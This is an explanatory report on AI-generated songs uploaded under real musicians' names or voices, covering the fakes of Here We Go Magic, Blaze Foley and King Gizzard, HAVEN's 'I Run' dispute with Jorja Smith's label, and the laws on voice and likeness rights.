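The indie rock band Here We Go Magic had not released music since 2015 when a song called "Water Spring Mountain" appeared under its name in 2025. Its former frontman, Luke Temple, woke up to messages from people asking about it, according to Michigan Public's *Your favorite band has a new single?* (2025). The song sounded nothing like the band. Temple thought it made sense to target them, "because who's to say we're even checking or paying attention."

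Emanuel Maiberg, who investigated the fake Blaze Foley song for 404 Media, similarly told RNZ that uploaders may have moved from stars like Beyoncé to hundreds of lesser-known artists, where each fake earns little but is less likely to be detected. The Fader's *Spotify responds after AI-generated song appears on late country singer's profile* (2025) reported that the Foley song, "Together," appeared in July 2025. Foley recorded rough, lo-fi country music, but "Together" was slick modern country. The accompanying picture showed a man who looked nothing like him.

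Chow gives a different reason for picking inactive artists, which is that their return would interest people. Some fans of Sophie or Uncle Tupelo will play a new song out of curiosity, while a new song by a band that releases one every month is easier to ignore.

Both explanations are probably right, although fans of inactive artists do notice fakes. Temple heard about the fake from fans, and a Foley fan complained about "Together" on Reddit. But often nobody has both the authority and the time to get a song removed. Spotify took "Together" down after 404 Media published its story, and when NPR asked about the Here We Go Magic song, Spotify said it would soon be gone. The known cases are only the ones somebody spotted, so if uploaders do choose artists whom nobody watches, their most successful fakes are still up.

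### What the artists know about the uploaders

None of these musicians has publicly identified the person behind a fake. Most of what they say about the uploaders is inference, some of it well supported.

| Case | Known | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Portman, "Orca" | Nothing about who uploaded it | Someone posed as her to a distributor and used AI trained on her albums |
| Campbell, AI covers | The songs were ones she had not put on Spotify | Someone copied her YouTube performances |
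| Campbell, copyright claims | A Vydia client using the name Murphy Rider | The client saw that she was missing from fingerprint databases |
| The Sweet Enoughs | The fakes had their own Spotify codes, so Bender's royalties did not include theirs | Someone uploaded them for money |
| Here We Go Magic | Nothing about who uploaded it | Someone chose the band because it was inactive |
| Foley, "Together" | SoundOn delivered it, and it carried the name of a company called Syntax Error | Someone told SoundOn they were Foley |

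Whoever made "Orca" may not have needed to train an AI on Portman's albums, as she believes happened. A few of her songs might have been enough, since Cork's imitator seems to have needed only a short clip and an ordinary music generator.

There is no evidence that whoever made the covers of Campbell's songs also filed the claims against her videos. LaManna said the incidents were separate and that Vydia had no connection to the covers. O'Brien called the timing suspicious. A stranger could also have read Rolling Stone's article that day and seen an easy target, but there is no evidence for that either.

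The safest inference is that the uploaders wanted money. Bender found a YouTube video in which a man explained how he had made more than $3,000 on Spotify from AI tracks. Maiberg found other AI-generated songs under the name Syntax Error, so the Foley fake was not a one-off prank. Dougie Brown of the trade body UK Music told AFP that the uploader wanted royalties from Portman's name, and that bots help small earnings add up. Bots may have added to the accidental streams of "Orca," but neither Brown nor Portman has shown this.

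### Harm beyond lost royalties

A single fake song can earn very little. An AI song on the page of Ormella, a British indie folk singer with 83,000 monthly Spotify listeners, had a thousand plays on its first day, which Chow valued at a few dollars. A thousand streams is also the minimum a song needs in a year before Spotify pays for it, so even a singer of Ormella's size may have enough fans for a fake to qualify quickly. She told Chow that the same song had appeared on another singer-songwriter's pages with different titles and covers.

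Musicians put far more than that into getting rid of a fake. Bender spent more than eight weeks on his and decided that chasing the smaller services was not worth the trouble. Shokin wrote two appeals and several emails about a 50-second video, and called a phone line that did not seem to work.

Fakes may also lead Spotify to recommend the real artist less. Gould, Bender's manager, worried that this would happen to The Sweet Enoughs because listeners disliked the AI songs. That is plausible, since the songs were on the band's own page, but Gould had no figures to show it. Craig McDonald, who owns the late Blaze Foley's label, Lost Art Records, called the fake "harmful to Blaze's standing," as quoted in A Journal of Musical Things' *Is Spotify streaming AI-generated songs based on dead musicians?*.

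Portman said she felt "really uncomfortable and disturbed" at the thought of people finding "Orca" on her profile. Temple cared less about the money than about the theft of the band's identity, after a decade of hard work that had barely paid. Campbell described a "weird limbo where I'm telling robots to take down music robots made," according to *AI cloned her voice then sued for her own songs* in The Slop, a site that calls itself an AI newsroom.

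As with Standards, the loss of new listeners is the hardest to measure. Ormella had just released a live EP recorded in her living room, intended as something "ungenerated," when the AI song overshadowed it. Campbell had never uploaded some of her songs to Spotify, so anyone who looked for them on her page there would have heard only the fakes. A good imitation may also do different damage from a bad one. Someone who finds birdsong on Annie's page will probably leave, but someone who discovers Portman through "Orca" may come to like a flawless voice that she doesn't have, and then find her real records a little rough.

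### Bender's petition

Bender's public complaints brought him hundreds of messages from musicians and fans, and he began compiling a list of suspect albums, many credited to dead artists. A petition in his name went up on Change.org on 26 September 2025, and about 24,000 people had signed it by mid-December. Supporters included Chaka Khan, Anderson .Paak, Willow Smith, Jacob Collier and King Gizzard and the Lizard Wizard.

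Bender's petition, *Protect musicians from fraud*, asks for a reliable authentication system for uploads, "two factor or otherwise." An accompanying open letter demands authentication from distributors and streaming services, and says platforms without it should face legal penalties. It also complains that how quickly a fake is removed depends on how important the artist is. Bender told Sainsbury that removing fakes one at a time was like swatting mosquitoes with the front door open.

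Two-factor authentication would not be enough by itself. It normally asks an account's owner for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. But the impostor uses his own distributor account, so the code would only confirm that the account is his. The request has to go to whoever already controls the artist page. Craig McDonald told Maiberg that before a new track goes on Foley's page, "you have to check in with me first, right?"

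Spotify began testing an approval tool along those lines in March 2026. Campbell told O'Brien that she was sceptical of such promises from a company that size but would try the tool. Ormella welcomed it, but Chow noted that it did nothing about fakes on other services.

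## King Gizzard and the Lizard Wizard: copies after the band left Spotify

King Gizzard and the Lizard Wizard, one of the acts that backed Bender's petition, withdrew its music from Spotify on 25 July 2025. The Australian psychedelic rock band was protesting against Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, who had led a €600 million investment in Helsing, a German defence firm that builds military drones and uses AI to analyse battlefield data. "Let's just go away from Spotify and see what happens," the band's frontman, Stu Mackenzie, told the Los Angeles Times, as quoted in *King Gizzard Has Left Spotify. What Now?*, the fan site KGLW's guide to hearing the band elsewhere.

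The 27 studio albums came down over several days because different labels and distributors had to withdraw them. The band's artist page stayed up with a single track, a remix King Gizzard had made for the Australian group Confidence Man. On 29 July, four days after the withdrawal, Spotify's own playlist of the band's essential songs had four tracks, down from 47. The Music's *King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard Pull Their Music From Spotify* described those four as "different renditions of the originals."

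### Jayilor on the "Phantom Island" page

The four renditions were probably the tracks that a fan named Scott Harvey pointed out to a reporter that November. Harvey had played "Deadstick," a song from the band's latest album, *Phantom Island*, and heard something like a ringtone version of it. Platformer's *Spotify's doppelgänger problem* reported that instrumentals had also replaced "Aerodynamic," "Grow Wings and Fly," and the album's title track. Listeners could play the instrumentals on the album's page and in playlists fans had made before the band left.

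Harvey said the copy had the "same artist name, same song name, same video artwork," and that he might have been fooled if he hadn't known the song. He saw a different artist's name only after he tapped "view album," which opened a different album page credited to an artist called Jayilor.

Platformer could find almost nothing about Jayilor except playlists containing its music, which consists of instrumental covers of popular songs. One of the most popular, a version of "Jai Ho" from the film *Slumdog Millionaire*, had nearly 16 million streams. Whoever was behind the name may not have meant to deceive King Gizzard's fans. Instrumental covers are ordinary background music, and the album page had Jayilor's name on it. Platformer guessed that Jayilor had hoped for a place on a playlist of covers and then got lucky.

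Platformer did not establish that anyone had made these tracks with AI. It had only compared them to Muzak, and a keyboard player could have recorded them. In the December article *King Gizzard Responds to Being Impersonated by AI on Spotify*, Tangermann nevertheless cited Platformer for the claim that the earlier impersonator had used AI.

### How a cover could replace the original

It is still unclear how Jayilor's tracks got onto the album page. One possible route is a Spotify feature that links copies of the same track licensed for different countries. Spotify's *Track Relinking* explains that when a listener tries to play a copy that is unavailable in their country, the app automatically looks for a linked copy that it can play there.

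If Spotify's software had wrongly linked Jayilor's "Deadstick" to King Gizzard's, the app would have switched to the cover when the band left and the original became unavailable everywhere. This would explain why the switch happened inside old playlists and why "view album" led to Jayilor, without anyone tampering with a playlist or posing as the band. But Spotify has not confirmed this, and the feature that replaces unavailable tracks is meant for copies of the same recording, not instrumental covers.

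Spotify told Platformer that because King Gizzard had removed its catalogue, the copies weren't "immediately caught through the usual checks." It did not describe the checks, but presumably at least one compares tracks with the genuine recordings in the catalogue, and King Gizzard's were no longer there. Murphy Campbell had a similar problem on YouTube, where the matching system apparently had no record of her performances when a stranger registered them. But Spotify had carried King Gizzard's recordings until July, and could have kept their audio fingerprints to check later uploads unless its licences required it to delete those too.

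Spotify removed Jayilor's versions after Platformer asked about them. If these were the four renditions The Music noticed in July, they had been on the service in place of the originals for about three and a half months.

### Earned or inherited plays

Together the four tracks showed more than 10 million streams, but some or all of those may have belonged to the originals, so the number of accidental streams may be lower.

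Spotify lets artists replace a recording without losing its play count. According to Spotify's *Re-uploading music*, the old and new versions need the same audio and metadata, including the title, artist name and duration. When two versions match, Spotify adds their plays together and shows the total on both, according to *What is track linking on Spotify?* by the distributor RouteNote. If Spotify had linked Jayilor's covers to the originals this way, the covers would have displayed King Gizzard's plays as well as their own.

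The original songs had time to collect plenty of streams before the band left Spotify. Kahn (2025) reported in *King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard Orchestrate Elaborate ‘Deadstick’ Single* that "Deadstick" came out as a single in April 2025, so it was on Spotify for more than three months. The album followed on 13 June and was there for about six weeks.

The main argument that the copy did not inherit the original's play count is that its audio was different. According to an older post on the Spotify Community forum, a new audio fingerprint creates a new recording with its own play count, so an instrumental cover should have started from zero. But a cover should not have appeared on King Gizzard's album page either, so the normal matching rules had evidently failed somewhere.

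The play count also seems too high for all the plays to have been accidental. If the swap began when the band left, the four tracks would have needed more than 90,000 plays a day between them, or about 23,000 each, to reach 10 million by mid-November. King Lizard Wizard, the AI imitator that appeared later that autumn, got about 32,000 plays for its most popular song in several weeks, even though Spotify recommended it to fans. The comparison is rough, because a track in a saved playlist gets played without anybody looking for it. Some people may also have chosen Jayilor's versions as background music, as they presumably did with "Jai Ho," and those plays would not be accidental.

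Most of the 10 million plays probably came from the originals or from people who didn't mind an instrumental. The play counts from just before 25 July would settle this, but Platformer gave only the November total. Some streams were certainly accidental, because fans played King Gizzard songs they had saved and heard Jayilor instead.

### King Lizard Wizard

In the second week of December 2025, a Reddit user reported that Spotify had put the song "Rattlesnake" by "King Lizard Wizard" in his Release Radar. It had the same title and lyrics as a song King Gizzard released in 2016. The user called it "a bad AI ripoff" and said he was closing his account, according to Tangermann's *King Gizzard Pulled Their Music From Spotify in Protest*, the article that brought the fake to wider attention.

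Every song on the profile had the same title and lyrics as a King Gizzard song, such as "Nuclear Fusion," "Gamma Knife" or "Sense." The cover art also looked AI-generated. Tangermann thought the uploader had fed the lyrics into a music generator and asked for the band's sound, which is the usual way to make an AI cover. Some tracks credited Mackenzie as composer and lyricist. The lyricist credit was accurate, and the credits made the songs look more genuine to anyone who opened them.

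| | Jayilor | King Lizard Wizard |
|---|---|---|
| Music | Instrumental covers | Songs with the band's lyrics |
| Made with AI | Not established | Almost certainly |
| Where fans met it | The band's album page and saved playlists | Release Radar and search |
| Name shown to fans | King Gizzard's | King Lizard Wizard |
| Reported audience | More than 10 million streams, some probably inherited | About 35,000 listeners |
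| Royalties | Not reported | None, according to Spotify |

*King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard Respond to AI Clone on Spotify* (Moderelli, 2025) reported more than 35,000 listeners for the profile, and *King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard’s Stu Mackenzie Reacts To Spotify AI* (Kahn, 2025) reported more than 34,000 a month. The A.V. Club's *It didn't take long for Spotify to supplant King Gizzard* reported more than 32,000 plays for "Rattlesnake" alone. If those numbers are from about the same day, the average listener played "Rattlesnake" no more than once, as would be expected if people came across the song, heard enough to register a play and did not go back.

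Reports also differ on how long the fake was up. Moderelli wrote on 10 December that it had arrived earlier that month, but also that it had gathered listeners over weeks. Tangermann dated the uploads to November, which fits better with the fake being up for several weeks. Engadget's *An AI copycat of King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard went unnoticed* (2025) also reported that it was up for weeks. The profile disappeared after Tangermann's story ran.

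### Reaching the band's fans from another page

King Lizard Wizard had its own profile, unlike the fakes of Standards and Emily Portman, but it still reached King Gizzard's listeners in two ways.

A listener could reach the imitation simply by searching for the band. Typing "King Gizzard" brought up the band's almost empty page at the top, with King Lizard Wizard directly below it, and the top song result was the fake "Rattlesnake." Unlike the names in Universal's lawsuit against Believe, "King Lizard Wizard" isn't misspelled, and a hurried reader could easily take it for a short form of the band's very long name.

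Release Radar is harder to explain, because a King Gizzard fan would not have been following King Lizard Wizard. The Reddit user may have once played the fake without noticing, or Spotify's software may have treated the two acts as related because the same people listened to both. In the second case, each fan who played the fake after searching for the band would have made Spotify more likely to recommend it to other fans. Spotify has not said which happened.

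McDonald's advice to give such uploads their own page would not have been enough to stop King Lizard Wizard, which already had one. The approval tool that Spotify later offered to artists would not have been enough either, because it covers releases credited to the artist's own name. Spotify would have had to notice that the fake's name resembled the band's.

The copy should not have been difficult to detect. Its titles matched, Mackenzie's name was in the credits, and there are few innocent explanations for a short EP with all of these signs. Spotify had also learned from Platformer in November that someone else's versions were appearing in place of King Gizzard's songs. Tangermann argued that Spotify should have been checking this band by hand above all others. The criticism seems fair, although the second fake may already have been online when Platformer's story came out.

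Spotify had announced a new spam filter and stricter impersonation rules that September. The filter, which Spotify was still rolling out, targeted mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to rank higher in search and very short tracks. A five-song EP would not have looked like a mass upload. The new rules required an artist's permission to clone their voice, but Spotify could enforce this only after somebody spotted the clone.

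### Royalties and legal claims

Spotify told several publications that it had removed the content for violating its policies and that "no royalties were paid out for any streams generated." At the rough rate KGLW gives for Spotify, $0.003 to $0.005 per stream, 32,000 plays of "Rattlesnake" would have earned about $100 to $160 before the distributor took any share.

Taken literally, the statement also means that Mackenzie earned nothing as the credited songwriter, though he would have earned money from an ordinary cover. Complete Music Update pointed out that a band leaving Spotify normally withdraws its own recordings, but other people's covers of its songs can stay. Spotify's existing licences generally cover the songwriting, and the publisher or collecting society claims the money. King Gizzard's songwriters may therefore have been owed a share of what Jayilor's covers earned, even though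 they had quit the service in protest. Publishers may be able to block a particular cover, but they rarely do.

A publisher can more easily block an adaptation, which changes the song itself, than an ordinary cover. Complete Music Update classed King Lizard Wizard's tracks as adaptations because it understood them to combine King Gizzard's lyrics with new AI-generated melodies. But Moderelli wrote that the melodies and structures were often King Gizzard's too, and Tangermann called the composition of "Rattlesnake" notably similar. The closer a track is to the original tune, the more it resembles a cover, and the weaker the argument for blocking it as an adaptation.

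The band might also have a claim over the use of its name. *When King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard quit Spotify* (Startup Daily, 2025) suggests a claim of false association under US trademark law, which would require the band to show that it had rights in its name and that listeners were likely to be confused. The Release Radar recommendation would help show likely confusion. The article considers a lawsuit unlikely, however, because litigation is expensive, damages would be small and Spotify had already removed the tracks. It also expects US "safe harbour" rules to protect Spotify, because they limit a platform's liability when it removes material after a complaint. Those rules suit a company that only hosts what others upload, but it is less clear that they should cover one that also recommends the material to fans.

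Removal was therefore the easy part once somebody had complained. In both cases, it was fans who first noticed the copies.

### What the missing songs changed

Most of the earlier fakes could get accidental streams because the real artist was on the service. Annie had followers and a new single, so a fake album under her name went to people who were expecting one. King Gizzard's copies, by contrast, seem to have done well because the band's real songs were gone.

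A fake normally competes with the original. Before July, anyone searching for "Rattlesnake" by King Gizzard would almost certainly have found the 2016 recording first. Once that recording was gone, the imitation became the top song result. Even a band that has stopped making music is usually protected by its older recordings, which are still on the service. Michigan Public noted that the imitation of Here We Go Magic would not fool any fan of its singer. A listener who doubted it could also compare it with the band's older records.

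After King Gizzard removed its recordings, its artist page and the *Phantom Island* album page remained on Spotify, as did the playlists and the fans who had kept their accounts. Jayilor depended on those playlists, and King Lizard Wizard depended on fans who still looked for the band there. An unknown band that removed its songs would not leave the same opening, because few people would be looking for them.

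Murphy Campbell's page had a smaller gap of the same sort, since she had never uploaded some of the songs that the fakes copied. Several other acts that left Spotify in 2025, including Massive Attack, Deerhoof and Godspeed You! Black Emperor, have large enough followings to be vulnerable in the same way. Platformer concluded that artists must keep watching a platform even after they leave it. That is an odd thing to expect of a band that left in protest, and it may be hard to do, because a band that has quit has little reason to keep checking its account.

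Fans criticised King Gizzard for leaving Spotify while staying on Yandex Music, a Russian service. The band replied that it had never delivered music there and that the songs were up illegally. They were apparently the band's real recordings rather than imitations, but the band had again learned from its fans what was available under its name.

The A.V. Club reported that the King Lizard Wizard tracks were also on YouTube, with Mackenzie credited in the same way. Spotify's assurance about royalties did not cover the YouTube copies. King Gizzard had not left YouTube, so play counts there would have shown how well the fakes did alongside the real songs, but The A.V. Club did not include any.

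## "I Run": a hit that listeners took for Jorja Smith

In October 2025 the British dance act HAVEN posted clips of a song called "I Run" on TikTok, and many listeners thought the singer was Jorja Smith, an English R&B performer who won the Brit Award for best British female artist in 2019. Smith had nothing to do with it. The King Gizzard copies reached fans through the band's name or something close to it, but "I Run" was released under HAVEN's own name, so it had no reason to appear on Smith's page. Listeners made the mistake by ear, often before opening a streaming app.

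HAVEN is the project of songwriter and producer Harrison Walker, who works with the producer Jacob Donaghue, also known as Waypoint. Walker sang the vocal himself, then put it through Suno and asked for "soulful vocal samples," according to *The music industry is getting used to AI* (Beck, 2025). The result was a smooth female voice singing a single verse over synthesisers and a drum-and-bass break. The first release did not name a singer.

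A popular theory on TikTok was that HAVEN had got hold of an unreleased Jorja Smith song. Smith posted a video denying it and wrote "it's not meeeee" in the comments, according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025). HAVEN, meanwhile, was promoting "I Run" with the hashtag #JorjaSmith. A video that seemed to show the rapper Offset playing the song in a DJ set also went viral and later turned out to be fake, according to Slashdot's *Viral Song Created with Suno's genAI Removed From Streaming Platforms*. It is unclear who made it.

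The song already had an audience when it reached streaming services at the end of October. Americans streamed it about 290,000 times between 31 October and 3 November, and more than 3.5 million times over the same four days the following week. It climbed to No. 11 on Spotify's US chart.

Nobody knows how many of those plays were accidental streams, since plenty of people liked the song. Kamyla Gooden, a 26-year-old listener, told Beck that "I Run" made her think she might enjoy electronic dance music, but she stopped liking it when she learned about the AI. She felt misled about the AI but does not seem to have thought the singer was Smith, so her plays would not count as accidental streams. Smith had denied singing on the song in a short video before it took off on streaming services, but the video, which she later deleted, probably reached far fewer people than the song did.

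### Takedown notices and the charts

The first notices came from The Orchard, the Sony Music company that distributes Smith's records, and from the RIAA and the IFPI, which represent record companies in the United States and internationally. They alleged copyright infringement and the "misrepresentation" of another artist. Spotify told Beck that it had removed "I Run" for breaking its impersonation policy, and by about 14 November most major services had dropped it. The Music's *HAVEN.'s Viral Hit 'I Run' Removed From Streaming Platforms Amid AI Speculation* found that it still played on Tidal and YouTube.

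The removals came in the middle of a chart week. "I Run" had entered the UK singles chart at No. 56, according to Official Charts' *I RUN*, and early figures for the following week put it at No. 9 on Monday and No. 7 on Wednesday. The song was missing from the full chart that Friday. The Official Charts Company reportedly said that it had suspended the song because of the takedown notices and that its policy excludes music "believed to potentially be infringing".

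Billboard kept "I Run" off the US Hot 100, where many people had expected it to appear. Complex's *HAVEN.'s Viral Track "I Run" Embroiled in Charts Controversy Over AI Speculation* quotes Billboard's explanation that it may withhold songs in active copyright disputes. Billboard mentioned "dozens" of notices.

Both chart companies acted on the notices alone, without objecting to AI as such or deciding whether the voice was a copy of Smith's. That worked quickly for Smith, but it would work just as quickly for somebody with a bad claim. Strangers used YouTube's system to claim Murphy Campbell's own performances, and a musician could lose a chart position because of a false notice at the right moment, which a later apology would not restore.

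Australia's chart did count the song, which debuted there at No. 8. In August 2026 the Australian charts barred wholly AI-generated songs after an AI-assisted cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" reached No. 4, according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Generated Songs Banned From Australian Charts After Madonna Cover Reaches No. 4* (2026). Songs must now be "substantially human made." If Walker's account is true, "I Run" would probably pass, since he says he wrote and sang it and the rule doesn't address whose voice a song resembles.

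### The version with Kaitlin Aragon

While "I Run" was off the streaming services, singers on TikTok posted covers of it. An unaccompanied version by Kaitlin Aragon, from Phoenix, drew more than 700,000 likes. HAVEN asked her to record a vocal to replace the one made with Suno, and the new recording reached Spotify and Apple Music on 21 November, a week after the removals.

| | Original | Version with Aragon |
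|---|---|---|
| Voice | Walker's, changed by Suno | Aragon's |
| UK singles chart | No. 56, then suspended | No. 9 |
| Australian singles chart | No. 8 | No. 9 |
| US Hot 100 | Withheld | Fell just short |
| Royalties from Spotify | None, according to Spotify | Not reported |

The new version spent 11 weeks in the UK Top 40 and 24 in the Top 100, lasting until May 2026, according to Official Charts' *Chart history of I RUN*. In February it reached No. 1 on an American dance radio chart, with about 669 plays in a week, according to Cantor's *HAVEN. & Kaitlin Aragon’s “I Run” Earns #1 On Dance Radio Chart*. HAVEN therefore seems to have lost a few weeks in Britain and Australia because of the removal. The loss may have been greater in the United States, where the song never made the Hot 100 debut that people had predicted.

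But Brandon De Oliveira, co-founder of Broke Records, one of HAVEN's labels, was unhappy about the change. He told Beck that a "bigger industry player" had forced it and that he didn't know whether that player had the right to do so.

### What Smith's label alleges

FAMM, the independent label that Smith owns, said on Instagram on 29 November that HAVEN had used AI to make Walker sound like Smith, and had used Smith's name without permission to suggest that she was singing. Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track* quotes the label as saying that HAVEN's team "seemed to rely on public confusion as a key part of ..."

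There is fairly good evidence that HAVEN knowingly used the song's resemblance to Jorja Smith. *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* (Townsend, 2025) reports that FAMM published screenshots of since-deleted HAVEN posts with the #JorjaSmith hashtag. HAVEN could also have ended the speculation at any time by saying who was singing, but FAMM said it "appeared to revel in the confusion" (*This isn't just about Jorja*, MusicRadar). A HAVEN spokesperson came close to agreeing, telling Billboard that "it was more so just embracing that it does sound like her." The spokesperson thereby conceded that HAVEN knew about the resemblance and used it, but not that HAVEN created it on purpose.

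FAMM also said that HAVEN's representatives had asked whether Smith would sing on a remix. It ignored the request, which it took as an attempt to "legitimise" a track the public already believed was hers. Producers with a viral song often approach a better-known singer, so the request may have been innocent. But the choice of Smith suggests that HAVEN's team did not see the likeness as an unimportant coincidence.

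FAMM also alleges that HAVEN sent the track out through four distributors to get around the usual takedown procedures. A notice normally removes the copy that one distributor delivered, so a copy from another can stay up until a second notice arrives. The explanation may be more ordinary, since three labels released "I Run" together and they may not all use the same distributor. Broke Records also openly told Beck that it had tried to get the song uploaded again because it believed HAVEN owned the copyright. Outsiders can't tell from repeated uploads alone whether the uploader is dodging a notice or disputing it.

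FAMM believes that AI trained on Smith's catalogue generated the song's lyrics and melody. It therefore says both versions infringe her rights, and it wants a share of the royalties. It promised to divide any award among Smith's co-writers according to how much each had contributed to her catalogue.

The claim has to take this form to cover the second version, Aragon's recording, which made the money. That version doesn't imitate Smith's voice, so it could have taken only the words and tune from her. If a person wrote those, FAMM has little basis for objecting to it.

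### How the makers reply

Walker and Donaghue say they wrote and produced "I Run" themselves. Savage reports in *Jorja Smith's record label hits out at 'AI clone' song* that they showed Billboard videos of their original computer files. Walker said he used AI "to transform solely my voice," and the pair deny referring to Smith in their Suno prompts. Stereogum's *Jorja Smith's Label Seeking Royalties For Viral AI Song* called HAVEN a "pseudo-artist," which is unfair to Walker, who has released music under other names since 2018. In a 2021 interview, he said his favourite part of making a track was cutting up and distorting his own vocals.

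They were slower to talk about Suno. An early trade report said only that the vocals were Walker's own, "run through layers of processing and filtering." Donaghue mentioned the use of AI in a reply to a fan, and the fuller admission to Billboard came after the takedowns.

HAVEN's own records could settle some of this. Dated project files might show a melody taking shape before anyone opened Suno, and the prompts would show whether anyone typed Smith's name. The training allegation is harder to test. Suno has admitted training on copyrighted recordings, but it is not known whether Smith's were among them. Even if they were, that would not prove that the song's voice came from hers. Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race* raises the possibility that Suno produces something like Smith's voice when a user asks for a soulful female voice, and the possibility that the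 likeness was chance.

The dispute seems to have gone quiet. In January 2026, the law firm CMS's *AI, voice cloning, and the future of music royalties* still described the training allegation as unproven, and there does not appear to have been a court ruling or an announced settlement since. Aragon's version kept selling in the meantime.

### Who profited from the first version

Spotify said it had paid no royalties on the original, in much the same words it used about King Lizard Wizard a few weeks later. At Spotify's rough rate per stream, the 3.5 million American plays from 7 to 10 November would have earned between $10,500 and $17,500 before the distributors and labels took their shares. But those plays were spread over several services, and Spotify's statement covers only its own. It is not known whether Apple Music, Tidal or YouTube paid anything.

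Nobody has said that Spotify compensated Smith with any of the money it held back. If Spotify left these plays out of the count, as it does with bot streams, Smith gained no more than any other artist with her number of streams. She also didn't get a songwriter's share, as the writer of a remade song would, because nobody has shown that "I Run" copies an existing composition.

The larger reward came later, from Aragon's version. By 12 November about 25,000 TikTok posts had used the song. Townsend reported over 503,000 videos, with 1.95 billion views in total, by 1 December. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but most of the growth on TikTok seems to have come after the original left Spotify. People who followed those videos to a streaming service found Aragon's version, which paid royalties in the normal way. British sales and streams have since earned it a gold certification,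 for 400,000 units, and David Guetta was among the DJs who remixed it.

HAVEN and its labels lost the income from about two weeks of streams but kept the fame. Aragon gained a hit, although the terms of her deal are not public. Smith could probably have been paid if she had agreed to the remix. FAMM said, "We could have cut a cheque in a backroom deal."

Withholding royalties works much better against an uploader who has nothing to sell but the imitation. King Lizard Wizard's profile was worthless once Spotify took it down, but HAVEN had a song that people wanted and could replace the voice that had caused the trouble.

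Nobody can tell how much of the song's popularity came from the confusion. In HAVEN's defence, the song lasted 24 weeks with a different singer, which would have been unlikely if people had played it only because they took it for Jorja Smith. But TikTok had thousands of catchy dance clips that October, and the rumour about Smith gave people a reason to talk about this one.

### Why copyright does not cover a voice

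Copyright protects particular works, such as a recording or a composition. Smith's label can act against someone who copies one of her records or sings her lyrics without a licence, but it has no copyright in the sound of her voice. American law explicitly prevents the owner of a recording from using that copyright to stop someone else from making a new recording that imitates it, a rule that human impressionists and tribute bands depend on.

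In the best-known earlier case, an anonymous producer's 2023 song "Heart on My Sleeve" used AI to imitate Drake and The Weeknd and drew millions of streams before services removed it. The imitated voices alone gave the artists' label no copyright claim, so YouTube's removal reportedly rested on a short sample of an existing recording in the song.

Complete Music Update distinguishes between training an AI music generator and using it to imitate a singer. Training involves copying recordings and songs, which may infringe copyright, although Suno has argued that American "fair use" rules allow it. Imitation exploits the singer's voice. Where singers have a right to control that, it is usually a publicity or personality right, which covers commercial use of a person's identity. Suno has accepted that it needs artists' consent to use their voices, and its licensing deal with Warner Music lets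 users generate songs with the voices of Warner artists who opt in.

Britain has no personality right, so FAMM's best argument there is probably passing off, a rule against misleading the public into thinking that one trader's goods are another's. Smith would have to show that she has a reputation, that HAVEN misled people into connecting the song with her, and that this damaged her. Her reputation is not in doubt, and the hashtag helps to show that people were misled. But the song carried HAVEN's name throughout, and damage may be hard to prove when Smith's own records were still on sale beside it. CMS adds that imitating a singer's tone and phrasing without a clear disclaimer could amount to false attribution, crediting a person with work they did not do.

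CMS doubts the royalty claim. It says a court may consider the contribution of Smith's recordings insubstantial if "I Run" does not reproduce her lyrics or melodies, and that Suno may be more liable for the training than HAVEN. National copyright laws also apply only within their own borders, so a British court may be unable to rule on training that took place abroad.

American states have gone further. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a car advertisement after its agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. Applying California law, the judges required that the voice be distinctive and widely known, and that the imitation be deliberate and made to sell a product. Walker's denial that he ever mentioned Smith would matter a great deal under that test.

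Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, was the first state law written to address AI voices. It protects a person's voice, whether real or simulated, if listeners can readily identify it as that person's. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists signed exclusively to them, and makers of tools designed mainly to produce unauthorised copies can be sued too. Suno would probably argue that it is a general music generator, not such a tool. A British singer suing British producers would also have to show why Tennessee law applied.

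The NO FAKES Act would create a US federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor from Tennessee, said people deserved protection from "deceptive deepfakes and digital impersonation" (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

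The NO FAKES Act would require platforms to take down imitations that the person imitated had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Shortly before the committee vote, Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for imitations as well as respond to complaints. In mid-July the bill was on its way to the full Senate (Siler, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Both houses must pass it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, or its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

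Denmark's government instead proposed amending copyright law in 2025 to let anyone demand the removal of realistic AI imitations of their face, body or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. It aimed to have the change in force by 31 March 2026.

A voice right would have given Smith a direct claim for money over the first recording of "I Run", without her having to argue about who wrote the melody. It would not have got the song off Spotify much sooner, because the notices and Spotify's own policy did that within about two weeks of release, faster than Spotify removed the fake album from Emily Portman's page. Nor would it have covered Aragon's version, except perhaps through an argument that the imitation had made the song famous.

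A legal right to one's voice would also make it necessary to distinguish one singer's sound from another's, which is hard because some soulful female singers naturally sound like Smith. A court would have to decide how many listeners must be fooled, and whether the voice or a hashtag fooled them.

### Other soundalikes, and Sony's count

Most soundalikes are not promoted with a hashtag naming the artist they resemble. In October 2025, the Welsh rock band Holding Absence complained about Bleeding Verse, an act that had named the band as an inspiration. Bleeding Verse admits to using AI-assisted instruments and vocals, and for a time it overtook Holding Absence in Spotify listeners. Those listeners presumably knew what they were playing, so the streams were not accidental, even if Holding Absence lost some of its audience to Bleeding Verse.

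The singer Victoria Monét called her resemblance to Xania Monet, an AI-generated soul singer with a similar surname, "uncanny". She found it hard to believe that nobody had used her name in a prompt, but accepted that she could not be certain the AI had trained on her music. Smith was in a similar position, but she also had the posts as evidence.

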